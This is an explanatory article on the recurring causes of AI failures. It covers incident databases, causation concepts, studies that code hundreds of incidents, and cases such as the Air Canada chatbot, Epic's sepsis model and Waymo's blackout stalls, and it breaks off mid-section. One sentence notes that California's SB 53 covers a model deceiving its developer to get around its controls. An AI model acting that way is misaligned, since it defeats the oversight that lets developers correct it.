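# Why AI systems fail: recurring causes across documented incidents

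## What counts as an AI failure, and what counts as its cause?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. The consequences of a failure range from a small refund dispute to a death. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists examples including a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash and a facial recognition system that causes an innocent person's arrest. Researchers and international bodies now collect reports of such events, much as aviation authorities do for accidents and near misses, in the hope that developers will stop repeating them. Much of what we know about why AI systems fail comes from those collections and from court rulings, official investigations and experiments that examine single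 failures more closely.

### Incidents, hazards and failures

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm or nearly did. Official definitions differ mainly on whether near misses count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "incident" only for events that have caused injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a hazard.

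The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), by contrast, count an event as an incident if only the surrounding circumstances prevented harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. A danger that has not yet appeared in any event goes into a separate category called "issues".

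Legislators have chosen narrower terms because a legal definition determines who must report what. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as death, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers one kind of event even if it harms nobody. This is when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and thereby materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

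"Incident" is also a broader term than "failure" in the everyday sense. A fraudster who clones a voice to extort money causes an AI incident, even though the voice software did what its user wanted. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 and placed 64 of them under scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual imagery. In most of those, the technology worked. We can learn most about failure from the other incidents, in which a system, or the people and organisations around it, did not do what somebody could reasonably expect of them.

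### The public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AIID. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether to accept it. Most new incidents, however, come from a few people. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has contributed 902, more than half of the database, while anonymous contributors account for 156 and the next named person for 93. An entry has a number, a title, a date and one or more published reports, usually news articles. Incident 1695, for example, is based on an Australian broadcaster's story about an AI medical scribe (a program that transcribes appointments) that put a false claim of drug use into a patient's record.

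Titles in the AI Incident Database often include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors record publicly documented allegations and do not judge every factual claim themselves (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The highest incident number on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1697 on 21 September 2026. The numbers are labels, so the exact total may be slightly lower. Paeth and colleagues counted just over 750 incidents in 2024.

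The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also accepts cases from the public. Sidhu and colleagues report that its definition requires a sudden event that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm. The word "controversies" in the name suggests that the repository covers more than accidents.

The OECD's monitor instead currently draws only on press articles, although the OECD is developing a submission form. A news service clusters articles from around the world into events. A small language model discards the clusters that seem irrelevant, a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither, and a third writes the title, the summary and the classification. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Each entry gives a date and usually a country, the industry, the people affected,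 the type of harm and often the system's degree of autonomy. A machine-written paragraph then justifies the label.

In mid-September 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) listed roughly 17,000 entries, about ten times as many as the AIID. That total includes both incidents and hazards, and hardly anyone would call some of the hazards failures, such as an appeal by the UN's human rights chief for stronger regulation.

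Adding the collections together would not give a number of failures either. A new register, ai-incidents.eu, opened with 25,824 records merged from seven sources, but several records may describe the same event, according to Heute's *Wenn KI versagt*, an Austrian news report of October 2026. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or one for every family. Voluntary reporting also skews any sample of this kind, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges about its own analysis of the AIID.

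For anyone who wants to know why systems fail, the more serious gap is that the entries contain little information about causes. The OECD lets users filter its monitor by industry, harm, task, autonomy and several other fields, but not by cause. The AIID hosts a classification of technical causes, in which analysts must mark each cause as "known" or "potential", but by 2024 they had applied it to only 188 incidents. The OECD's separate framework for people who file reports directly is better, because it includes a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause of the harm or a contributing factor, though reporters need to know what those terms mean to answer it.

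### Three kinds of cause

The proximate cause of an incident is the last event or condition that directly produced the harm. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse without being sufficient for it. A latent condition is a weakness that design, management or regulation built in long before the event, and that shows only when something triggers it; the term comes from the study of accidents in organisations. (Lawyers use "proximate cause" in another sense, for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability.)

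In a recent AIID entry, for example, a delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in March 2026 after failing to detect the glass. The missed detection is the proximate cause. If glare made the pane harder to see that day, the glare was a contributing factor. If the manufacturer had chosen sensors that cannot register glass, or had never tested the robot near any, that was a latent condition, present for months before the crash. The entry's title establishes only the proximate cause. Press reports also tend to leave out latent conditions, because finding them usually takes access to the company's files, while any bystander can see the proximate cause.

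The standard test for causation is counterfactual. A factor was a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and a contributing factor if the harm would have been less likely or less severe without it.

The test can count too many factors as causes. The robot would not have hit the shelter if the city had never built one, but nobody learns anything from that, so investigators consider only factors that someone could and should have changed. The test can also miss causes. Suppose that a robot has a faulty sensor and a faulty brake, and that either fault alone would have led to the same crash. Removing just one fault would not have prevented the crash, so the test counts neither as a cause, although the crash plainly had one. The test also has no definite answer until someone specifies what would have replaced the factor. "Without the robot" might mean that a human courier made the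 delivery or that nobody did.

Engineers handle the first two problems with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and branches backwards into its causes. If two branches are joined by an AND, the harm required both, so removing either would have prevented it; if they are joined by an OR, either was enough alone. Sidhu and colleagues note that Simon Mylius has drawn such trees for AI incidents, using language models to propose causes from the written reports. Trees built this way can include only causes that the reports mention or that a model can guess.

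Most real trees contain several ANDs, so one event usually has several causes, and the shares in a table of causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a researcher studies ten incidents and finds poor training data in six, an inattentive operator in five and a missing test in four. The shares are 60%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 150% because the researcher recorded an average of 1.5 causes per incident. When the shares add up to exactly 100%, the compilers usually allowed only one cause per incident, so the total reflects their coding form far more than the incidents. These percentages also cannot be used to divide the blame for a single event, because if an accident needed both the poor data and the inattentive operator, correcting either would have prevented all of it.

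### A small case: the Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price, applied for the refund within a week and spent the following months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline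 still did not pay the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 were damages and the rest interest and fees. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for what a chatbot told a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the company's website.

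If the harm is that Moffatt bought full-price tickets in the false belief that a refund would follow, the proximate cause is the chatbot's wrong answer and the latent condition is the missing check. Air Canada's site stated one rule in two places, and apparently nobody had compared the statements, or nobody had acted on the difference, until a customer sent in a screenshot. The decision does not describe the airline's procedures; it finds only that the company failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The weakness could have gone unnoticed as long as no bereaved customer asked about refunds after travel. Air Canada's refusal of the refund claim came too late to cause the purchase, but it turned a misunderstanding into a lasting loss, so it is a contributing factor. All three pass the counterfactual test for the money Moffatt was missing by the spring of 2023.

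The correct policy page did not cause the loss, since the chatbot would have misled Moffatt even if the page had not existed. The page was a safeguard that did not work. Air Canada in effect applied the counterfactual test to its customer, arguing that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. That may well be true, but the tribunal rejected the argument because the airline could not explain why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. A factor, such as a customer not checking the policy page, can pass the counterfactual test without that person being at fault.

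The size of the damages depends on what is assumed would have happened without the wrong answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. But it calculated the loss as the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, as though Moffatt would have taken the same flights at the lower price. These two assumptions would lead to different amounts.

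Nobody established why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a Canadian law firm's note on the ruling, points out that it is unclear whether it used AI at all. A language model may have invented the rule, or an employee may have typed an outdated one into a script years earlier. The second case might not count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, even though the same check would be missing in both.

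Several causes recur in incidents as different as a refund dispute and a road death. Systems meet conditions their tests did not cover, learn from skewed data or from the effects of their own outputs, and optimise a measurable substitute for the real goal. Human supervisors overlook or mishandle their errors. Companies exaggerate what a system can do, use it for purposes nobody has validated it for, and release it widely before testing it enough. Ordinary software faults and hostile users add to the damage, which lasts longer when people detect problems slowly or lack good ways to correct them.

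## What do studies that code hundreds of incidents find?

Because the databases contain so little about causes, several research groups have read the reports behind the entries and assigned causes themselves. This process, called coding, turns news stories into counts. The counts differ enormously. Even among researchers who allowed for both technical and other explanations, the technology accounts for anything from an eighth of incidents to three quarters, mainly because they selected different incidents and recorded different things about them. (Other researchers have coded incidents involving AI agents, outages of commercial AI services, and the question of who was responsible.)

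### How a coding study works

One of the largest studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18.

The researchers searched public databases, court filings, regulators' announcements and press reports. They kept a case if AI played a material part, if it affected at least one minor, and if the report contained enough detail to code. Of the final cases, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID.

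Next the team wrote a codebook, a list of categories with a definition for each. They borrowed categories from earlier research, tried them on some of the incidents and added new ones where none fit. Two team members then coded the remaining incidents independently. The team compared their answers on a random 150 incidents, settled disagreements by discussion and counted the results.

The comparison matters because a category is of little use if two careful readers apply it differently. The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents on which the coders agree, but they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

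κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "technical" and "other" and agree on 80. If each coder uses each label half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, 25 under each label. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, meaning the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If both coders instead label 90% of incidents "technical", chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.1, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

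Jiao and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and got 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes, their term for how a system failed. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The score for failure modes is at the bottom of the tentative range, and Jiao and colleagues call every finding that depends on those codes provisional. If the two coders used each category about as often as it appears in the final codes, they chose different failure modes for roughly one incident in four.

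High agreement does not make the codes correct, either. Two people who read the same mistaken news story will probably agree about it.

### Studies of failed technology

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduces the classification of technical causes that the AIID hosts. "Open source" here means publicly reported. The classification covers the goal of the system, such as translation; the methods its developers used, such as a particular kind of neural network; and the technical causes of the failure, such as unrepresentative training data.

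News stories seldom describe how a system works internally, so the annotators have to infer most of their labels. They identify the system's goal, look up earlier incidents with the same goal, infer the likely method from those, and then infer the likely causes of the failure. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it likely.

The annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of the first 41 incidents. They marked 49% of all labels as known and 51% as potential, but those labels include goals, which are nearly always known, so the share of causes marked as known is probably well below half. The annotators' early guesses can also influence later ones. If they blame skewed training data for the first few face recognition failures, they are more likely to blame it for the next one.

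Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, set out to challenge a common assumption in debates about AI ethics, namely that the systems under discussion work. They filtered more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository down to 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They then tagged each case and merged the tags over several rounds until they had ten types of failure in four groups:

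- **Impossible tasks**, which no system could perform. Researchers at Harrisburg University, for example, announced in 2020 that they could predict criminality from a person's face.
- **Engineering failures**, meaning mistakes in design or implementation, and missing safety features.
- **Post-deployment failures**, which appear when a system meets new conditions, attackers or unexpected interactions.
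- **Communication failures**, in which a vendor falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what a product can do.

The last group greatly widens what counts as a technical failure, because it includes products that run exactly as their engineers built them but do less than the vendor promised.

*SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) merged about 2,400 entries from the AIAAIC repository, the AIID, the AI Vulnerability Database and the smaller "Where in the World is AI?" collection. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 132 concerned safety, 62 security (protection against unauthorised access or manipulation) and 46 both.

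The study attributes each incident either to misbehaviour, in which the system did not do what its makers intended, or to misuse. Misbehaviour accounts for 75% of all 240 incidents, including 123 of the 132 safety incidents but only half of the security incidents. One researcher coded all the incidents, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed. The safety results also depend heavily on one company, since Tesla's driver-assistance systems account for 50 of the 132 safety incidents.

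### Studies that include people and organisations

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024. Two coders, who could record several causes per incident, found organisational causes in 58% of the incidents, human causes in 34%, technical causes in 12% and governmental causes in 4%. In 5%, a cause was a problematic function that developers had built deliberately. The reports gave no cause for 15 incidents.

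The most common organisational cause was a failure to tell people how a company would use their data or to ask for their consent. This is unsurprising because the sample consists of privacy incidents. The human causes include deliberate abuse, excessive trust in AI and the public's lack of trust in it. When more than 56,000 South Korean parents opposed a plan for AI textbooks and delayed it, the coders treated the parents' distrust as the cause of an incident, though it seems more like a response to a perceived risk.

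The sample also leaves out relevant reports. The researchers initially selected 210 of the 622 reports in the AIAAIC repository because they were labeled "privacy" or "ethical". When they checked 20 of the other reports, 12 also met their definitions. If that proportion held for the rest, the researchers left out about 250 relevant reports, more than they selected. They saw similar patterns in the 12, but 12 reports are too few to establish that the others follow those patterns.

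Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident only one failure mode, the one closest to the harm. They classified 779 of their 1,331 incidents (59%) as human, organisational and contextual deployment failures, 297 (22%) as misuse, 196 (15%) as model or other technical failures, and 59 (4%) as data-handling failures. The largest single category, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms". It covers cases where a company or institution deployed a system that did not meet the setting's expectations about safety or suitability for children.

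For example, My AI, the chatbot Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues regard this as primarily a violation of contextual norms. Raji and colleagues might well have called it a missing safety feature, which they count as an engineering failure. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they put the incident in different categories.

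The coders in the child study agreed least when distinguishing violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair belong to the same broad group, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts for individual categories.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model instead of human coders to classify incidents from the AIID. Its causal categories record whether a human or an AI system acted, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Sidhu and colleagues trace these categories to a scheme for classifying risks. They are easy to apply to thousands of entries but show little about how the failures happened. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a chatbot that invents a refund rule could both count as unintentional acts by an AI system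 after deployment.

Language models can apply some codebooks consistently. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents from the three main databases. On a test set of 100 incidents, the model reached a kappa of 0.92 with a human coder. It agreed closely with a smaller Claude model about the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90), but less closely about who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). The study coded risks and companies rather than causes, and models may do worse on causes because incident reports so often omit them.

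### Where the results agree and differ

| Study | Incidents | What the coders recorded | Share attributed to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittaras and McGregor | 41 | Technical causes only | All, by design |
| Raji and colleagues | 283 | How the technology did not work | All, by selection |
| May and colleagues | 240 | Misbehaviour or misuse | 75% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | The failure closest to the harm | 15% |
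| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | 202 | Any number of causes | 12% |

The 75% and the 15% are compatible because "misbehaviour" describes what a system did, not why. If a carmaker releases unfinished software and a car crashes, the crash counts as misbehaviour, but someone coding the incident with an organisational category available might well have blamed the release.

The studies' findings on misuse are more consistent. It accounts for 22% of incidents in the child study and 25% in May and colleagues' sample. It is more common in broader collections. By Atherton's count, it makes up 43% of recent additions to the AIID, and Allmendinger and colleagues placed 43% of their 9,001 incidents under malicious actors and misuse.

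Organisational causes were the most common in both studies that included them, at 58% and 59%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because one study allowed several causes per incident and the other only one, and their categories differed. Still, coders seem to choose an organisational cause most of the time when it is an option. One reason may be that organisations cause most failures. Another may be that the category fits almost any incident, because a company could nearly always have prevented it by doing something differently.

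### What the counts can establish about causes

All these percentages depend, sometimes heavily, on which incidents are in the sample. Of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents, 43% involved misuse and 13% concerned failures and limitations of AI systems. When the researchers kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to financial filings by companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), misuse fell to 8% and system failures rose to 30%. The coding was the same, but the matching removed most misuse incidents because fraudsters do not file annual reports.

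Journalists make a similar selection before researchers do. In the child study, 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which draws on press articles. Reporters tend to cover sudden, shocking or legally significant events, so a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot rarely makes the news unless it ends in a tragedy or a lawsuit. Sexualisation is the most frequent specific harm to individual children in the study, but Jiao and colleagues warn that this reflects what becomes public and does not show that sexualisation outweighs the slower harms.

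Incident databases also leave out the systems that never caused an incident, so they can't be used alone to work out whether one kind of system causes incidents more often than another. Suppose that 60% of recorded incidents involve systems that nobody outside the company had tested. How strongly this supports outside testing depends on the share of all systems that lack such tests. If 60% lack them, the untested systems cause incidents as often as the tested ones. If only 20% lack them, the untested systems cause incidents six times as often, because (0.60 / 0.20) / (0.40 / 0.80) = 6. If 90% lack them, the untested systems cause incidents only a sixth as often.

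Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. Cars account for 76 of the safety incidents that May and colleagues studied and health care for 14, but this does not show that AI is more dangerous on the road than in a hospital. Comparing the risks would require the number of journeys and diagnoses involving AI, and some assurance that the press is as likely to notice a misdiagnosis as a crash. Similarly, a rising annual count could reflect worse systems, wider use or more active reporting.

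Coding only one cause per incident also hides the conditions that contributed to it. In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded the incident as a reliability failure, which is the proximate cause. They attribute its severity to a procedure that didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before police responded, but this latent condition appears nowhere in their totals. Their category for inadequate oversight contains at most eight of the 1,331 incidents. We would expect a count that low from a rule that selects the failure closest to the harm, even if poor oversight contributed to hundreds of incidents.

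Coders who work from public reports also often have to guess. In 112 of the child-related incidents, they could not tell from the reports what harm an individual child had suffered, but they still assigned each incident a failure mode. They would also have to guess why the Air Canada chatbot gave a wrong answer.

Companies could correct some of these guesses, but they rarely do so in their required filings to investors. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for AI incidents in US securities filings and found a specific disclosure for only 1.3% of them. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar rate in their own study, where companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 1.7%.

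These figures do not show that companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A misleading picture in Google's search results, for example, is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Companies also publish information elsewhere, such as in recall notices. Still, for almost every incident in these samples, the filings contain no company account that researchers could compare with the press reports. Another 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no company registered with the SEC.

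### What such records are still good for

Researchers who defend these records generally do not claim that the records measure risk. Jiao and colleagues present their results as counts of coded incidents, test no hypotheses and make no causal claims. They argue that such work at least ties lists of possible harms to observed events and can identify patterns worth investigating with stronger methods.

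Pittaras and McGregor had a practical use in mind. A company building a translation system could look up earlier translation failures and check its own product for the same faults. This can help even when a label is only a plausible guess, because testing for an absent fault is usually a much smaller problem than missing a real one. Disagreement between classifications is also less damaging for this purpose. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, different schemes are useful for different questions, so a database can usefully include several.

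I find this defence convincing for checklists, but not for setting priorities. A developer can learn from the records that a fault has occurred and should be on the list. To decide whether to spend more on it than on another fault, the developer also needs to know how often each occurs in comparable systems, which the records do not show.

Some conclusions don't depend on how often each kind of failure occurs. Raji and colleagues wanted to refute the assumption that deployed AI systems generally work as advertised, and a large, varied set of counterexamples is strong evidence against it even if the set is unrepresentative. A single case can also expose a gap in a safeguard. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images from ordinary photographs of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no age check or warning for its users could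 have told them what was happening or given them a chance to refuse.

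## Why do systems that did well in tests fail in use?

A test measures how well a system does on data that developers usually collect in a few places over a limited period, but the system then has to work elsewhere, later and on other people. Statisticians speak of a distribution shift when values, or combinations of values, occur at different rates in use than in the data the system was built or tested on. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites unreliable performance across distributions in health care, lending, wildlife conservation and education. Sometimes a system fails even though the data have hardly changed, because the test was misleading from the start.

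### How the data can change

Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, from a patient's age, temperature and blood results. Call those inputs X, and call the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis, Y. P(X) then stands for how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(Y) for how often sepsis occurs, and P(Y | X) for how often it occurs among patients with the same inputs. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) lists three types of shift:

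- Covariate shift, or changed inputs: P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The new hospital has older patients, but patients of the same age and condition run the same risk as before.
- Prior probability shift, or changed prevalence: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Sepsis is rarer in the new hospital, but the patients who have it look just like those in the old one.
- Concept drift, or a changed relation between input and outcome: P(Y | X) changes. The new hospital treats infections earlier, for example, so the same blood results now mean a lower risk.

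These types overlap. If sepsis becomes rarer and nothing else changes, a patient with a given fever is less likely to have sepsis, so P(Y | X) changes too.

A change in prevalence can ruin an alarm that still detects exactly as well as before. Take a test with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of those who don't. If 200 out of 1,000 people have the disease, the test finds 160 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are really ill, is 160 / 240, or 67%. If only 20 out of 1,000 have the disease, the test finds 16 and wrongly flags 98, and the positive predictive value falls to 16 / 114, or 14%. In general:

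positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A developer who tests a product on a sample with many sick people can truthfully report that 67% of its alarms are correct. A hospital that uses the product on every patient can still find that six out of seven alarms are false, because a smaller share of its patients have the condition.

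### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

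*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model detected a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The low prevalence of sepsis, about 7%, helps explain the 12% but not the fall in the AUROC. The AUROC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, which doesn't depend on how many patients have sepsis.

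Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its timing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh added that, given these differences, Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Changing the definition alters P(Y | X), because patients with the same records get different labels, even though the patients have not changed.

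A model's performance also depends on the patients it is used on. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a study of nine hospitals, where the Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and highest at the two where fewer than 5% did. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. How common sepsis is doesn't by itself change the AUROC, so the likelier explanation is that very sick patients without sepsis resemble those with it.

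Performance often drops outside the developer's test sites, but not always. Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model across 11 sites, well below the range Epic reported. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, scored 0.79 in outside evaluations, close to the 0.80 in the company's own.

### Shortcuts

A machine-learning system trained to detect a disease uses whatever predicts the outcome in its training data, even if it is unrelated to the disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on an incidental pattern that stops working in other circumstances.

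Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. The mark appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A model that relies only on the mark will be right 90% of the time. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the X-rays for testing, the model will also be right about 90% of the time on those, because the accidental link between the mark and the disease will be in the test set too. Testing on more X-rays from the same hospital would measure the model's accuracy there more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the problem. At a second hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone, the model would classify every patient as having pneumonia.

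Epic's first model may have used a similar shortcut, in medical records rather than images. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so those orders predict the diagnosis very well but are of little use as an early warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how another Michigan team examined the model's scores for 77,000 hospital patients. When the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

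All three figures come from the same hospital system, patients and model, so a change of place or population can't explain the difference. The 87% included many predictions that came too late to help. A test set drawn from the same records would have contained the same orders and produced the same inflated result.

Epic redesigned the model in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so it seems to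 depend much less on clinicians' own suspicions.

Most of its alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Its AUROC was highest at MetroHealth in Cleveland, at 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. The share was higher at Oregon Health & Science University, at 26%, despite a lower AUROC of 0.85, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

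### Thai clinics and San Francisco streets

Google developed a system to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Researchers had compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to grade, so the comparison couldn't show how often a busy clinic would produce images that were too unclear.

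Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep learning system to assess photographs of patients' eyes. Lighting, image quality and internet connections in the clinics differed from those in the laboratory. A dark or blurred photograph changes the model's input, even if the eye is like those in the training data. A slow connection isn't part of the input, so a test on stored images would never measure it, but it can delay the result until the patient has gone home.

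*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in the national programme, found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. This result is compatible with the nurses' experience, since diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure how many people will have to travel to a specialist because of a bad photograph. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

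In the third case, the system could handle the unusual situation until it occurred all over a city at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights along major roads. Social media videos showed driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

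Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of requests to remote staff. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a spike, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

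Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Nobody waits long if 15 arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait ten minutes. Testing one car at one dark signal would never reveal this, however often the developers repeated the test, because it treats requests as independent, when a power cut causes many at once.

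The videos leave little doubt that cars stalled, but the explanation comes from Waymo, which did not publish how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. The company paused the service during the outage and had its cars pull over. It also said it would give them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This change should reduce the number of requests, but it would also remove some human checks, so whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes.

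### Is "distribution shift" just another name for failure?

"Distribution shift", a difference between the test data and the data in use, is a useful explanation for a failure only if we can say which distribution changed and how much of the drop in performance the change accounts for. No two datasets are identical, so someone can find a difference after any failure, whether or not it caused the failure.

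Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this equation:

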